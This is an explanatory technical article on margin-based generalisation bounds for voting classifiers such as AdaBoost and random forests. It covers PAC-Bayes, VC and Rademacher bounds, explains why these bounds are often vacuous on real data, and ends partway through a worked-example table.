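# Margin bounds for majority-vote classifiers: why they are often vacuous, and whether margins explain how ensembles generalise

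## What are a majority vote, a margin and a vacuous guarantee?

A majority-vote classifier, or voting classifier, is a machine-learning model that combines many simpler classifiers. Each one predicts a label, and the ensemble chooses the label with the largest total weight of votes. Boosting and random forests, two standard methods for tabular data, both produce such classifiers. Biggs, Zantedeschi and Guedj (2022), in *On Margins and Generalisation for Voting Classifiers*, count weighted ensembles among the most effective algorithms in machine learning.

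Practitioners usually test such a classifier on data they kept aside. Learning theorists attempt the harder task of computing, from the training data alone, a number that the error on new data will very probably not exceed. For majority votes, the best-known approach uses the margin, which measures how decisively the vote favours the correct label. On real datasets, many of the resulting bounds are near or above 1, so they add little or nothing to the fact that an error rate is at most 1.

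### The weighted vote

Call the set of base classifiers, or voters, H, and their number |H|. Voter hᵢ has a weight θᵢ. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. With two classes, written −1 and +1, the vote on an input x is the sign of

θ₁h₁(x) + θ₂h₂(x) + … + θₙhₙ(x), where n = |H|.

The simplest voter in common use is the decision stump, which compares one feature with one threshold. For example, a stump might output +1 if the patient is older than 60 and −1 otherwise. In their experiments, Biggs and colleagues spread the thresholds evenly over the range of each feature, with six per feature and per class, so a two-class dataset with 20 features gives 240 stumps. Constructing these stumps doesn't require the labels.

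A tree from a random forest is a much stronger voter. It makes a series of such comparisons, and the outcome of each decides which comes next. Biggs and colleagues grew forests of ten trees with no limit on depth, each tree from a random resample of the data and a random selection of the features. These trees depend on the labels, but the guarantees below need voters chosen independently of the examples that enter the bound. Biggs and colleagues therefore grew the trees on one half of the training data and used the other half to set the weights and compute the bounds.

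Voting helps because errors can cancel. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of three voters that each err independently with probability p. An equally weighted vote errs only when at least two of them do, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or 0.216 for p = 0.3. Real voters trained on the same data seldom err independently, and depending on how their errors coincide, the vote can even do worse than its average member.

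### AdaBoost

A random forest gives every tree the same weight. AdaBoost, the boosting algorithm that Freund and Schapire (1999) explain in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, picks the voters and their weights from the data. It needs a weak learner, which is an algorithm that returns a classifier with a fixed advantage over guessing, however the training examples are weighted. In practice, the weak learner is often a search through all stumps for the one with the smallest weighted error, though this doesn't guarantee the advantage on every dataset. Høgsgaard (2026) sets out the procedure for m training examples in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* as follows.

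1. Give each example the weight 1/m.
2. Run the weak learner on the weighted examples to get a voter hₜ.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that hₜ gets wrong. The sum is its weighted error εₜ.
4. Give the voter the weight αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ), which is large for a small error and close to zero for an error close to one half.
5. Multiply the weight of every misclassified example by e^αₜ and that of every other example by e^−αₜ, then rescale so that the weights sum to 1. Go back to step 2.
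6. After T rounds, predict with the sign of α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x).

Suppose there are ten examples and the first stump gets two of them wrong. Its weighted error is 0.2 and its voting weight is ½ ln 4, about 0.69. Step 5 doubles the weight of the two missed examples and halves that of the other eight. After rescaling, the missed examples have weight 0.25 each and the rest 0.0625 each. The two missed examples now carry half the total weight, so the same stump would do no better than random guessing in the next round, and the weak learner has to return a different one.

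The numbers αₜ need not sum to 1. Dividing each by their total makes them sum to 1 without changing the sign of any vote, so AdaBoost's output fits the definition above.

### Margins

With two classes, the margin of a vote on an example is the weight voting for the true label minus the weight voting against it. It runs from −1, when every voter is wrong, to 1, when every voter is right. It equals the true label y (−1 or 1) times the weighted sum whose sign gives the vote. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) introduced it for votes in *Boosting the margin* to explain why AdaBoost's test error often keeps falling after its training error reaches zero.

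Take five voters with weights 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and four training examples.

| Example | Voters that are right | Weight for | Weight against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all five | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | first, second, third | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | first, second | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| D | third, fourth, fifth | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

The vote is right on A, B and C and wrong on D, so the training error is 1 in 4. On C only two of the five voters are right, but they hold most of the weight. On D three are right, but they hold too little weight to win the vote. The training error treats A and C the same, although the voters are unanimous on A, while on C moving 0.05 of the weight from one side to the other would produce a tie.

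The margin loss at a threshold γ, which is the share of examples whose margin is at most γ, keeps that information. In the table it is 0.25 at γ = 0, 0.50 at γ = 0.2 and 0.75 at γ = 0.5, where B counts because its margin is exactly 0.5. At γ = 0 the margin loss is the error rate with ties counted as errors. It never decreases as γ grows, and a vote with a small margin loss at a large γ is right by a wide margin on nearly all its training data.

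Biggs and colleagues multiply the margin by one half, so their scale runs from −½ to ½. A threshold of 0.1 on their scale is 0.2 on the scale used here, and γ² in their formulas becomes γ²/4. This difference is easy to overlook, and it changes numerical bounds a great deal. With more than two classes, the margin is the weight for the true label minus the largest weight for any single wrong label. For example, if three labels receive weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is correct, the margin is 0.2.

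### A guarantee for one classifier fixed in advance

In the simplest case, which involves no voting, someone fixes a classifier, then draws m fresh examples and counts its errors. The task is to use that count to bound the classifier's true error, meaning its error rate on the whole population the examples come from. All the bounds discussed here assume that examples come independently from one distribution and that new data will come from the same one. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the independence of the draws the only assumption that nobody can verify.

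Under that assumption, each example is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability p, the classifier's true error. The chance of seeing no errors in m tosses is (1 − p)ᵐ, which is at most e^−pm. If p is larger than ln(1/δ)/m, that chance is below δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, a classifier that makes no errors on all m of them has a true error of at most ln(1/δ)/m. For 2,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 3.0/2,000, or about 0.0015.

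When there are some errors, the same reasoning needs a measure of how surprising an observed error rate u is if the true rate is v. That measure is the small-kl, the KL divergence between two biased coins:

kl(u, v) = u ln(u/v) + (1 − u) ln((1 − u)/(1 − v)).

It is zero when u = v and grows as v moves away from u. The chance of an observed rate as low as u, or lower, when the true rate is v is at most e^(−m·kl(u, v)). Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, kl(u, v) is at most ln(1/δ)/m. To turn this into a limit on v, define the inverse small-kl, kl⁻¹(u, c), as the largest v for which kl(u, v) is at most c. It is the largest true error rate compatible with the observed error u at complexity cost c. There is no closed formula for it in general, but a computer finds it at once by bisection. The test-set bound then reads

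true error ≤ kl⁻¹(u, ln(1/δ)/m).

With no errors this gives 0.0015 again. With 100 errors in 2,000, an observed rate of 0.05, it gives 0.063. Many textbooks state the cruder form u + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which gives 0.027 in the first case, eighteen times as large, and 0.077 in the second. Using kl⁻¹ helps most when the observed error is small, because the excess over the observed rate then shrinks like 1/m, while the square-root term shrinks only like 1/√m. This matters for ensembles because a good one often has very few training errors.

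Langford uses exact binomial probabilities, which give a slightly better bound, and describes the resulting test-set bound as essentially perfectly tight. If the classifier's true error is large enough, the bound fails for exactly a fraction δ of test-set draws, so lowering it would make it fail more often than δ allows. However, it requires setting aside examples that could have been used for training.

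### The price of choosing

The argument fails when the same data are used both to choose the classifier and to count its errors. In an extreme example from Seldin, a learner tries to predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2m students, the training data cover at most m of them, and the learner may assign "even" or "odd" to each number as it likes. It can therefore choose an assignment with a training error of 0. But it can only guess for the unseen students, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected error is at least 0.25.

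If the number of candidates, M, is finite, the repair is to allow each candidate a failure probability of δ/M. The chance that the sample is misleading about any of them is then at most δ, so the bound holds for whichever candidate the learner picks. The term ln(1/δ)/m in the bound becomes ln(M/δ)/m. For one of 240 stumps with no errors on 2,000 training examples, the bound rises from 0.0015 to 0.0042. With a million candidates it would be 0.0084. The bound grows slowly with M because it depends on the logarithm of M, but it can still become too large to be useful. In the birthday example M is 2 to the power 2m, and the square-root form of the bound exceeds 0.8 at every sample size.

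The shares of δ need not be equal. Candidates that seem more promising can have larger shares, provided that the shares sum to no more than δ and are fixed before anyone sees the data. Langford illustrates how this division widens the interval with a rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If the days are test data, the interval for the rule's true error is 0.30 to 0.47. If they are training data and the rule was given one tenth of δ, the interval is 0.26 to 0.51.

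Counting fails when H is infinite, as it is for stumps that may take any threshold. The VC dimension, V, takes over the role of the count. It is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Stumps on a single feature, with either side allowed to be positive, can label two different points in all four ways, but no stump can label three points in a row plus, minus, plus. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. For straight lines in the plane it is 3. The point of the definition is that m examples admit 2ᵐ labellings, while a class of dimension V can produce at most mⱽ + 1 of them, and classifiers that label the sample identically count as one choice. In the version that Seldin proves, the amount to add to the training error is

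√(8 ln(2((2m)ⱽ + 1)/δ)/m).

The 2m appears because the proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. For V = 2, m = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.28, which is large for a single stump.

### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Both of these methods give every classifier in H either the same penalty or a penalty fixed before the data arrive. Both also concern the choice of a single classifier, whereas a majority vote spreads its weight over many. PAC-Bayes bounds apply directly to such weightings, and most other guarantees for votes are based on them.

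Two probability distributions over H enter. The prior P is any distribution fixed before seeing the data. The posterior Q is any distribution at all, and it may depend on the data in any way. Neither has to express a belief, despite the Bayesian names. The distance between them is the KL divergence,

KL(Q, P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

Let û be the average training error of classifiers drawn from Q. The theorem of Seeger and Maurer states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the m training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

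average true error under Q ≤ kl⁻¹(û, (KL(Q, P) + ln(2√m/δ))/m).

With a uniform prior P over the 240 stumps, KL(Q, P) is ln 240, about 5.5, if Q puts all its weight on one stump. This is the penalty for choosing one candidate from 240. The divergence falls to ln 10, about 2.3, if Q spreads its weight evenly over the best 24, and to zero if Q equals P. With a uniform prior it can never exceed ln |H|. At 2,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and an average training error of 0.20, the bound is 0.248 for the single stump and 0.241 for the spread over 24. Seldin compares the VC approach to a buffet, where guests pay at the door for everything on offer, and PAC-Bayes to a restaurant where they pay on leaving for what they took.

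The proof is short enough to follow.

1. Fix one classifier h, with training error u and true error v, and consider the quantity e^(m·kl(u, v)). Its average over all possible training samples is at most 2√m.
2. Average over the prior as well. Since P does not depend on the sample, the limit 2√m still holds.
3. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ), the prior average on the actual sample is at most 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
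4. For any posterior, the Q-average of a function f is at most KL(Q, P) plus the logarithm of the P-average of e^f. Apply this with f = m·kl(u, v).
5. The small-kl is convex, so its value at the average errors is no larger than its average. Dividing by m gives the theorem.

Only step 3 is probabilistic, and it involves only the prior. So with probability 1 − δ, the bound holds for all posteriors at once, including one that an algorithm chose by minimising the bound.

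Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* improved the constant in step 1 from ln(2m) to ln(2√m). At 2,000 examples this lowers it from 8.3 to 4.5, a modest improvement. There is little more to gain at this step, because the exact value inside the logarithm lies between √m and 2√m, as Germain and co-authors note in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015). Replacing kl⁻¹ with something larger that has an explicit formula gives many other, weaker PAC-Bayes bounds, as Alquier explains in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021).

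The theorem bounds the average error of voters drawn from Q, not the error of their majority vote. This average is the error of the Gibbs classifier, a randomised classifier that draws one voter according to the weights for each prediction. On a two-class example, the Gibbs classifier errs with probability (1 − margin)/2, which is the total weight of the voters that are wrong. In the five-voter table this probability averages 0.31, while the vote errs on 0.25 of the examples. The difference is much larger with many voters whose errors cancel. The Gibbs classifier may then err on a third of all examples while the vote is almost always right.

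### Vacuous, weak and tight

A bound is vacuous if it is 1 or more, because it is still true but excludes nothing. Whether a formula is vacuous depends on the data. For example, the VC penalty above, with V = 30 and δ = 0.05, is just over 1 at 2,000 examples and 0.13 at 200,000. A vacuous bound is not evidence that the classifier is bad. Langford remarked in 2005 that many bounds computed from training data had been extremely loose and only a small fraction had proved useful on real problems.

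A bound on the error rate can be below 1 and still be too weak to be useful. On a task with two equally common classes, tossing a coin gives an error rate of 0.5 without any data. A bound of 0.6 is weak here because the classifier could still be worse than the coin, so the bound gives no reason to use the classifier. Whether a bound is weak depends on the task. With ten equally common classes, guessing has an error rate of 0.9, so a bound of 0.6 would show that the classifier had learned something. If nine in ten examples belong to one class, always predicting that class has an error rate of 0.1, so even a bound of 0.2 is useless.

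A bound below 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip, can still be weak if it is far above the test error. For a classifier with a test error of 0.03, a guarantee that the error is at most 0.40 is correct and means the classifier does better than guessing. But it would hardly help anyone decide whether to deploy the classifier, and it explains very little of the classifier's success.

In the practical sense, a bound is tight if it lies close to the measured test error. Theorists also call a bound tight if it matches a known lower limit up to constant factors, as the bound in Høgsgaard's title does for AdaBoost's worst-case error. This match shows how the error scales with the sample size, the VC dimension and the weak learner's advantage, but not what the constants are. A constant of 10 can be enough to make a bound vacuous on a dataset of a few thousand examples.

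## Why would large margins limit the error on new data?

One experiment in *Boosting the margin* shows especially clearly that AdaBoost keeps improving after its training error reaches zero. Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee trained ensembles on "letter", a dataset in which the task is to identify a printed capital letter from 16 numerical features of its image. It has 16,000 training and 4,000 test examples. The voters were decision trees grown by C4.5, a standard tree-learning program. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. Bagging, which grows each tree on a random resample of the training data and gives all trees equal weight, reduced the error to 6.6% with 1,000 trees. AdaBoost reduced it to 3.1% with the same number.

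Schapire's lecture slides *Boosting* list what happened to the AdaBoost ensemble along the way.

| Rounds | Training error | Test error | Training examples with margin at most 0.5 | Smallest training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 8.4% | 7.7% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.55 |

After five rounds the ensemble classified every training example correctly. Yet its test error fell by more than half over the next 995 rounds, while the ensemble grew to more than two million tree nodes. The margins were still changing during those rounds, and the smallest margin in the training data rose from 0.14 to 0.52 between rounds 5 and 100.

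Bagging also produced large margins, but with a different distribution. In the experiments with C4.5, up to half of the training examples had a margin of exactly 1 after 1,000 rounds of bagging, meaning that every tree classified them correctly. No example had a margin that high with AdaBoost, which produced somewhat smaller margins on the easy examples and larger ones on the hard examples, so far fewer examples had margins near zero.

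### What the VC dimension predicted

The older analysis treats the finished ensemble as one classifier chosen from all the votes that T rounds could produce, and applies the VC bound to that set, which becomes richer with every round. If the base classifiers have VC dimension V, the VC dimension of the T-round votes is at most 2(V + 1)(T + 1) log₂((T + 1)e), a result the lecture slides *Foundations of Machine Learning* credit to Freund and Schapire. For stumps on a single feature, where V = 2, this limit is about 145 after 5 rounds and about 68,500 after 1,000.

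Ignoring logarithms, the VC bound adds a term to the training error that grows like √(VT/m), so going from 5 rounds to 1,000 multiplies this term by about 14. The analysis therefore suggests stopping at round 5, when the training error is already zero and the ensemble is small. On the letter data, stopping there would have given a test error of 8.4%, compared with 3.1% after 1,000 rounds.

A rising upper limit on the error is compatible with a falling error, but it can't explain the fall. The older analysis is sometimes right about overfitting, however. Schapire also shows a run of AdaBoost with stumps on a heart-disease dataset in which the test error rises as the rounds go on, so a good explanation has to allow for both falling and rising test error.

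### The 1998 theorem

For a finite set H of base classifiers with two classes, *Boosting the margin* proves the following. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every weighted vote over H and every threshold γ > 0 satisfy

true error ≤ margin loss at γ + c √((ln m · ln |H| / γ² + ln(1/δ))/m),

where c is a constant. Raising γ lowers the second term, the penalty, but lets more examples count towards the margin loss, and since the theorem covers all thresholds at once, the user may pick the best one after seeing the data. The number of rounds T does not appear, and neither does the algorithm that chose the weights. The theorem applies to bagging as much as to boosting.

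The proof uses the fact that when a vote has large margins, a small random sample of its voters would nearly always reach the same verdict, just as a poll of a few hundred people will usually predict the winner of a landslide. Small samples can produce few enough different votes for the counting argument for M candidates to work.

1. Draw N voters independently, picking voter hᵢ with probability θᵢ each time and allowing repeats. Give the drawn voters equal weight and call the result a small vote. On a given example, score a drawn voter +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The mean of this score is the margin of the original vote, so the small vote's margin is an average of N independent scores centred on the original margin.

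2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its mean. The chance that the small vote's margin lands more than γ/2 above the original margin is at most e^(−Nγ²/8). The same limit holds for landing γ/2 or more below it.

3. Consider new data. Where the original vote errs, its margin is at most 0. Then either the small vote's margin is at most γ/2, or it has strayed upwards by more than γ/2. So the true error of the original vote is at most the small vote's true margin loss at γ/2, averaged over the random draw, plus e^(−Nγ²/8).

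4. Pass from new data to training data. There are at most |H|^N small votes, and this list does not depend on the data. The margin of a small vote can take only N + 1 values, so only N + 1 thresholds matter. By Hoeffding's inequality for each combination and a union bound over all of them, with probability at least 1 − δ no small vote has a true margin loss that exceeds its training margin loss by more than √(ln((N + 1)|H|^N/δ)/(2m)).

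5. Return to the original vote, now on the training data. If its margin on an example is above γ, the small vote's margin is at most γ/2 only if it has strayed downwards by at least γ/2. So the small vote's training margin loss at γ/2 is, on average, at most the original vote's margin loss at γ plus another e^(−Nγ²/8).

6. Add the pieces:

true error ≤ margin loss at γ + 2e^(−Nγ²/8) + √(ln((N + 1)|H|^N/δ)/(2m)).

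The small votes exist only in the proof, so using the bound doesn't require drawing any voters. The proof uses the threshold γ/2, halfway between 0, where errors begin, and γ, so that the small vote can deviate by the same amount in steps 3 and 5. To make the inequality hold for every N at once, the proof assigns each N a failure probability of δ/(N(N + 1)). These probabilities sum to δ, and dividing δ this way adds only a small logarithmic term to the bound.

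A larger N makes the small votes approximate the original more closely, but it also increases the number of small votes the union bound must cover. Schapire and his colleagues choose N = (4/γ²) ln(m/ln |H|), rounded up. The second term in step 6 is then at most 2√(ln |H|/m), and the third is about √(2 ln m · ln |H|/(γ²m)). The third term dominates for large m and has the form given in the theorem.

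### Where 1/γ² comes from, and where the rounds went

The factor 1/γ² appears for the same reason that a poll needs more respondents when opinion is closely split. A margin of 0.5 is a 75–25 split, and a margin of 0.02 is a 51–49 split. It takes 625 times as many respondents to tell the second split from a tie as to tell the first, because the error of an average shrinks only as 1/√N. With 16,000 examples and a million base classifiers, the formula for N gives 113 voters at γ = 0.5 and 2,822 at γ = 0.1.

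A small vote is a list of N choices from H, so the logarithm of the number of small votes is N ln |H|. This replaces the ln M in the bound for one classifier chosen from M candidates. In the older analysis, the corresponding term is proportional to VT, so it grows with the number of voters in the ensemble. The term in the margin bound grows instead with the number of voters needed to imitate the ensemble, which is about ln(m)/γ². An ensemble of a million trees therefore gets the same bound as one of a thousand if both choose their trees from the same H and have the same margins on the training data. More rounds change the bound only by changing the margins, and on the letter data they raised the smallest ones.

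The principle that simpler rules generalise better therefore still holds in a modified form, despite the experiment that seemed to contradict it. Even a very large ensemble can generalise well if a simple rule closely approximates it.

An artificial example in the same paper shows why zero training error is not enough. Its base classifiers are very simple. Each gives either the same label everywhere or one label at a single point and the other label everywhere else. For each of the m training examples, the ensemble includes one classifier that is right at that point and gives the opposite label elsewhere, and one that gives the example's label everywhere. With equal weights, the vote of these 2m classifiers is correct on the entire training set but tied everywhere else, so the ensemble has memorised the data and learned nothing about new points.

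This majority vote has a margin of just 1/m on every training example. With 2,000 examples that is 0.0005, and detecting such a small lead would take a random sample of millions of voters. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee, which is the right result here. The example also shows that voting can do more than smooth out its members' predictions. Averaging simple classifiers can produce a very complex one that overfits, and a tiny margin is a sign that this may have happened.

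The bound extends to two cases that matter for real ensembles. With k classes, any of the k − 1 wrong labels might overtake the right one in the small vote, so ln(mk) replaces ln m in the proof. H can also be infinite, as with trees that may split at any value of a feature. The VC dimension V then replaces the count |H|, and the term ln m · ln |H| becomes V ln²(m/V), apart from constants.

### Faster rates

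Later work kept the sampling idea or replaced it, and improved the way the penalty depends on m, γ and H. For finite H, a common notation makes the differences easy to see. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, compare the main results in a similar way. Write L for the margin loss at γ, and

B = (ln m · ln |H| / γ² + ln(1/δ))/m.

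The 1998 bound is then L + c√B, where c is a constant that may differ from one bound to the next.

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented bagging, proved in 1999 that if every training example has a margin of at least γ, then

true error ≤ cB.

The penalty no longer has a square root, so if B is 0.01, it falls from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants. This happens for the same reason that the bound was ln(1/δ)/m for a classifier with no observed errors. Step 4 of the proof uses the square-root form, which is looser than necessary for a small vote with no training examples at or below the threshold.

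Gao and Zhou (2013), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, state Breiman's bound with its constants. Put R = 32 ln(2|H|)/(mγ²), where γ is now the smallest training margin. If γ exceeds 4√(2/|H|) and R is at most 2m, the true error is at most

R(ln(2m) + ln(1/R) + 1) + (1/m) ln(|H|/δ).

This faster rate depends on the smallest margin in the training set, so a single mislabelled example with a negative margin makes the bound inapplicable, even if the other 15,999 examples have margins above 0.5. The same example would hardly change the 1998 bound, because it would raise the margin loss by only 1/16,000.

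Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, dispensed with the small votes altogether. They measured the complexity of H by its ability to fit noise. Give each training input a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the base classifier whose predictions correlate most strongly with the signs, positively or negatively. The average size of this best correlation, over random signs and random samples, is the Rademacher complexity of H, written R(H) here. It is close to 1 if H can match almost any pattern of signs. For a finite H it is at most of order √(ln |H|/m), and for a class of VC dimension V it is at most of order √(V/m). For a threshold γ fixed in advance, their result gives

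true error ≤ margin loss at γ + (4/γ) R(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

Choosing γ after seeing the data adds a small term to the bound. The proof replaces the count of errors with a ramp, a function of the margin that is 1 up to margin 0 and then falls linearly to 0 at margin γ. The ramp lies above the error count and below the margin loss, and its steepness, 1/γ, gives the bound its 1/γ factor. The bound doesn't depend on the number of voters because a weighted vote's correlation with the random signs is the weighted average of its voters' correlations, so it can't exceed that of the best single voter. The set of all weighted votes therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as H.

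Compared with the 1998 theorem, this removes the factor ln m for finite H. For an infinite H, the penalty √(V/(γ²m)) replaces √(V ln²(m/V)/(γ²m)). The bound still shrinks only like 1/√m. For votes with no training errors, Koltchinskii and Panchenko proved a faster rate that depends on how simple H is. If γ is the smallest training margin, their bound for V = 2 is of order 1/(mγ)^(2/3), compared with 1/(γ√m) for the 1998 bound without its logarithms. The gain shrinks quickly for richer classes, and at V = 10 the rate is about 1/(m^0.53 γ^0.95), hardly different from the old one. Their theorem does not specify the constant in front, because the proof uses an inequality whose best constants are hard to find. In their experiments with AdaBoost they set this constant to 1, which worked well.

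A gap remained between Breiman's fast rate, which tolerates no exceptions, and the slow rate, which tolerates any number. Gao and Zhou closed it. Their k-th margin bound sorts the training margins from the smallest upwards and lets γ be the k-th of them. The k − 1 examples below it then count as if they were errors. If γ exceeds √(8/|H|), then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ ln |H|/m + kl⁻¹((k − 1)/m, q/m),

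where q = (8/γ²) ln(2|H|) ln(2m²/ln |H|) + ln |H| + ln(m/δ).

The inverse small-kl interpolates between Breiman's bound and the 1998 bound. For k = 1, the observed rate is zero and the bound is of order ln(m)/m, like Breiman's. The order is the same for any other constant k, such as the second or tenth smallest margin. If k is a fixed fraction of m, the excess over the observed rate is of order √(ln(m)/m), as in the 1998 bound. One version of the bound holds for the best k, so a user can accept small margins on a few difficult examples in exchange for a larger γ.

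Gao and Zhou proved a second bound directly in terms of the margin loss. In rate form it reads

true error ≤ L + c(√(L·B) + B).

This is Breiman's rate when L = 0 and the 1998 rate when L is constant, and it changes gradually in between. For example, if B is 0.01 and 4% of the training examples have margins of at most γ, then √(L·B) + B is 0.03, while √B is 0.1. The proof follows the 1998 argument but replaces Hoeffding's inequality in step 4 with an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance. A rare event's frequency varies less from sample to sample than a common one's, so the bound can include a smaller allowance for chance when a small vote has few low-margin examples.

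This second bound also figured in a dispute over margin theory. Breiman had argued against the theory partly because his bound, which depends on the smallest margin, was sharper than the 1998 one, yet an algorithm that maximised the smallest margin did worse on test data. Gao and Zhou showed that a bound based on the whole distribution of margins is, under mild conditions, sharper than Breiman's, so the sharpness of his bound is not a reason to single out the smallest margin. This removes the theoretical part of Breiman's argument, but it does not by itself show that margins are the right explanation.

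### Why AdaBoost produces large margins

All of these bounds describe what follows if the margins are large. Explaining the letter experiment also requires showing why AdaBoost makes them large. If the weak learner has advantage β, every weighted error εₜ is at most ½ − β.

The argument follows the weights that AdaBoost gives to the training examples. In each round, before rescaling, the total weight shrinks from 1 to Zₜ = 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)). In the earlier illustration with ten examples, εₜ was 0.2 and the total fell to 0.8. Over T rounds, an example's weight is multiplied by e^(−s) in all, apart from the rescaling, where

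s = α₁yh₁(x) + α₂yh₂(x) + … + α_T yh_T(x).

The weights start at 1/m and sum to 1 after each rescaling, so the average of e^(−s) over the training examples equals the product Z₁Z₂…Z_T.

Now let A be the sum of the numbers αₜ. The margin of an example is s/A. If it is at most γ, then s is at most γA, and e^(γA − s) is at least 1. The share of such examples is therefore at most the average of e^(γA − s), which gives

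margin loss at γ ≤ e^(γA) Z₁Z₂…Z_T.

Each round contributes one factor, e^(γαₜ)Zₜ, to the right-hand side. Høgsgaard calculates that for γ = β/2 the product of these factors is smaller than e^(−β²T), which is at most 1/m once T reaches ln(m)/β². The margin loss is a whole number of examples divided by m, so it must be zero if it is below 1/m. Therefore, after about ln(m)/β² rounds, every training example has a margin greater than β/2.

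With 2,000 examples and an advantage of 0.1, this takes about 760 rounds and guarantees margins above 0.05. By the same calculation at γ = 0, the training error reaches zero after at most about 380 rounds. So even in the worst case the theory allows, the ensemble may make no training errors for a long stretch while its guaranteed margins are still rising. This can happen because the weights are proportional to e^(−s). The examples with the smallest margins therefore carry the most weight even when the ensemble classifies every example correctly, and the next voter has to do well on them.

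For finite H, putting γ = β/2 into Breiman's bound gives a limit on AdaBoost's true error of order

(ln m · ln |H| / β² + ln(1/δ))/m,

which does not get worse if the algorithm runs for longer. It does get worse if H is complex relative to the number of examples, or if the weak learner has only a small advantage.

The second condition is less certain to hold than the first. In practice, the weighted errors εₜ tend to rise over the rounds as the examples with high weight become harder, and they may approach one half. *Boosting the margin* leaves open when they rise slowly enough for the margins to stay large. In its experiments with stumps, AdaBoost greatly reduced the training error but could not produce large margins, because a stump makes many more errors than a tree on the reweighted data. A stump is also much simpler than a tree, which lowers the complexity term and may compensate for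 the smaller margins. On the heart-disease data it evidently did not compensate enough, and Schapire attributes the overfitting there to the stumps' small advantage and the small dataset.

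## Why do the guarantees come out vacuous on real data?

In *Boosting the margin*, Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee call the first margin bound "too loose to give practical quantitative predictions" and claim only that it explains the shape of the learning curves. They plotted its penalty for a million base classifiers and δ = 0.01, and concluded that the bound becomes meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples. With 10,000 examples, even if every training margin is above the threshold γ, their formula gives a bound on test error of 0.35 at γ = 0.5, 0.61 at γ = 0.25 and more than 1 at γ = 0.125. The versions for infinite H are even looser.

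In *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, Langford and Shawe-Taylor complained that margin bounds often give only the meaningless prediction that the error rate is below 1. They thought their own bound was tight enough to consider using in real decisions. However, their bound limits the sum of the squared weights, whereas the bounds for votes limit the sum of the weights, so the two measure margins on different scales. If 4 of 100 voters share all the weight equally, a margin of 0.5 on the scale used here is only 0.1 on theirs.

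Rates such as c√B can't show how loose a bound is, because the constant c is unknown. Two later bounds for votes have explicit constants.

### Two bounds with their constants

The first is Gao and Zhou's k-th margin bound, given above. Replacing (k − 1)/m with the margin loss L at γ gives kl⁻¹(L, q/m) + ln |H|/m, with the same q and the same condition that γ exceeds √(8/|H|).

The second bound comes from Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes*, who regard their result as essentially the same as Gao and Zhou's. A year later, Biggs and colleagues noticed that an intermediate step of the proof was much sharper than its final line. On the scale from −1 to 1, this sharpened version is

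true error ≤ kl⁻¹(L + 1/m, (⌈8γ⁻² ln m⌉ ln |H| + ln(2√m/δ))/m) + 1/m,

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. It holds for a threshold fixed in advance.

Both are categorical bounds, whose proofs approximate the vote by drawing single voters at random according to the weights, as the 1998 proof does. The second bound uses ⌈8γ⁻² ln m⌉ draws, which is enough to make the chance at most 1/m that the approximation's margin on an example differs from the vote's by more than γ/2. The formula includes 1/m twice because such differences can occur on both the training data and new data. Each draw also adds at most ln |H| to the complexity term in the PAC-Bayes theorem.

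Gao and Zhou's bound is larger for two reasons. Their proof requires the imitation to be accurate on all m training examples at once, while the other proof requires this only on average, so theirs uses roughly twice as many draws. Their proof also divides δ among all possible numbers of draws, which adds ln 2 to each draw's contribution to the bound. The condition on γ arises because the proof considers only thresholds that are multiples of 1/|H|, and this grid is too coarse for small margins when there are few voters.

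The original form of the Biggs–Guedj bound shows how much the algebra after the main argument can cost. It replaces kl⁻¹ with a simpler, larger expression and rounds up some constants. The result is

true error ≤ L + √(C·L/m) + (C + √C + 2)/m, where C = 2 ln(2/δ) + 19γ⁻² ln |H| ln m.

Biggs and colleagues found this version vacuous in almost all the cases they tried, and left it out of their main comparison.

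### A worked example

With 100 voters, 2,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, in a favourable case the vote classifies every training example correctly with a margin above γ, so that L = 0.

At γ = 0.5, the second bound requires ⌈32 × 7.60⌉ = 244 draws. Each draw contributes ln 100, or 4.61, for a total of 1,124. The confidence term ln(2√m/δ) adds 7.5. Dividing the sum by 2,000 gives a complexity term of c = 0.57. When the observed error is zero, kl⁻¹(0, c) equals 1 − e^−c, which is 0.43 here. The two 1/m terms hardly change this value.

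The same calculation at other thresholds gives the following.

| Threshold γ | Draws in the second bound | Sharpened Biggs–Guedj bound | Gao–Zhou bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| just below 1 | 61 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
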